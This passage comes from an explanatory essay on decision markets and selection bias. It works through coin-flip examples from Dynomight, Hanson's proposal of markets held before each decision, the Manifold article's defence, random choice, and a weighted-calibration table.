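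Dynomight's second example removes that safeguard. Each day the organiser has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the market and flipping the higher-priced coin, and an equal chance of revealing B's type. In 1,000 repetitions, the market closes before the announcement about 500 times. If B has the higher price until then, the organiser flips it all 500 times and gets 295 heads. In the other 500 repetitions, the organiser flips B only in the 295 where it always lands heads. B therefore lands heads on 590 of its 795 flips, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents.

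That price remains biased until the decision. It is calibrated over all 795 flips of B, but not within the 500 made without the announcement, where B lands heads only 59% of the time. Choosing B over A in those cases lowers the chance of heads by just one percentage point. But if A landed heads 70% of the time, traders would still value B at 74 cents, and the mistake would lower the chance of heads by 11 points.

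Hanson proposes holding a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. A bet on flipping B pays out only if the organiser flips it at that point, so traders no longer have to consider what the organiser might learn later. The organiser can still benefit from waiting, which raised the number of heads from 600 to 836 in the first example.

The Manifold article defends decision markets on practical grounds. It objects that the coin market needs exact odds, a scheduled revelation and a choice that depends predictably on that one market. It compares these conditions to the artificial boundaries that let a party win an election with a minority of votes, but accepts that designers of decision markets must avoid them. Manifold traders also used conditional markets to choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors contest and won 4–3, though the article doesn't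 consider this a meaningful test.

### Which assumptions decide the dispute

The two sides largely agree about the coins but disagree about how often real decisions resemble them. Hanson's position assumes that the prices at the moment of decision reflect everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. *Decision Selection Bias*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, states that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses different information from the prices. Hanson's assumption is plausible if an organisation follows closing prices automatically and no relevant news arrives between the close and the decision. It probably fails if executives treat the prices as advice and also use private information.

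Even when Hanson's condition is met, a decision-maker who always follows the prices never tests the price for a rejected option, so traders can still profit by getting a good option rejected. Choosing at random can solve both this problem and the one Hanson's condition addresses, because a lottery does not depend on hidden information. If voters in Anders_H's example chose the president by tossing a coin, an attack would be equally likely after either result.

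The chance of picking B can vary from case to case, as long as the decision-maker records it. Suppose there are 500 easy decisions, where B succeeds 90% of the time, and 500 hard ones, where it succeeds 30% of the time. The decision-maker picks B in 4% of the easy decisions and 50% of the hard ones.

| Type of decision | Times B was picked | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
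| Easy | 20 | 18 | 25 | 450 |
| Hard | 250 | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| All | 270 | 93 | | 600 |

A forecaster who always gave B a 34% chance of success would be calibrated on the 270 decisions where the decision-maker picked B. But the weighted total gives the correct result, which is that B would succeed in 600 of the 1,000 decisions, or 60%. If the chances of the decision-maker picking B are unknown, the analyst must estimate the weights, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can do this without bias.

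Hanson points out that randomly skipping a planned change should do much less harm than randomly making an unwanted one. Skipping shows what happens without a change the decision-maker wanted, but it cannot test the forecasts for changes the decision-maker never intended to make.

If decision-makers use private information in most cases, the organiser can let bets stand only when a lottery made the choice and refund the rest. The prices then estimate what each option would cause, but traders have little reason to correct them. Suppose a one-year contract costs 50 cents and a trader believes it is worth 80 cents, so she expects to gain 60% if the bet stands. If the chance of that is only 5%, her expected return is 3%, less than the 4% that the Manifold article says a savings account might pay.
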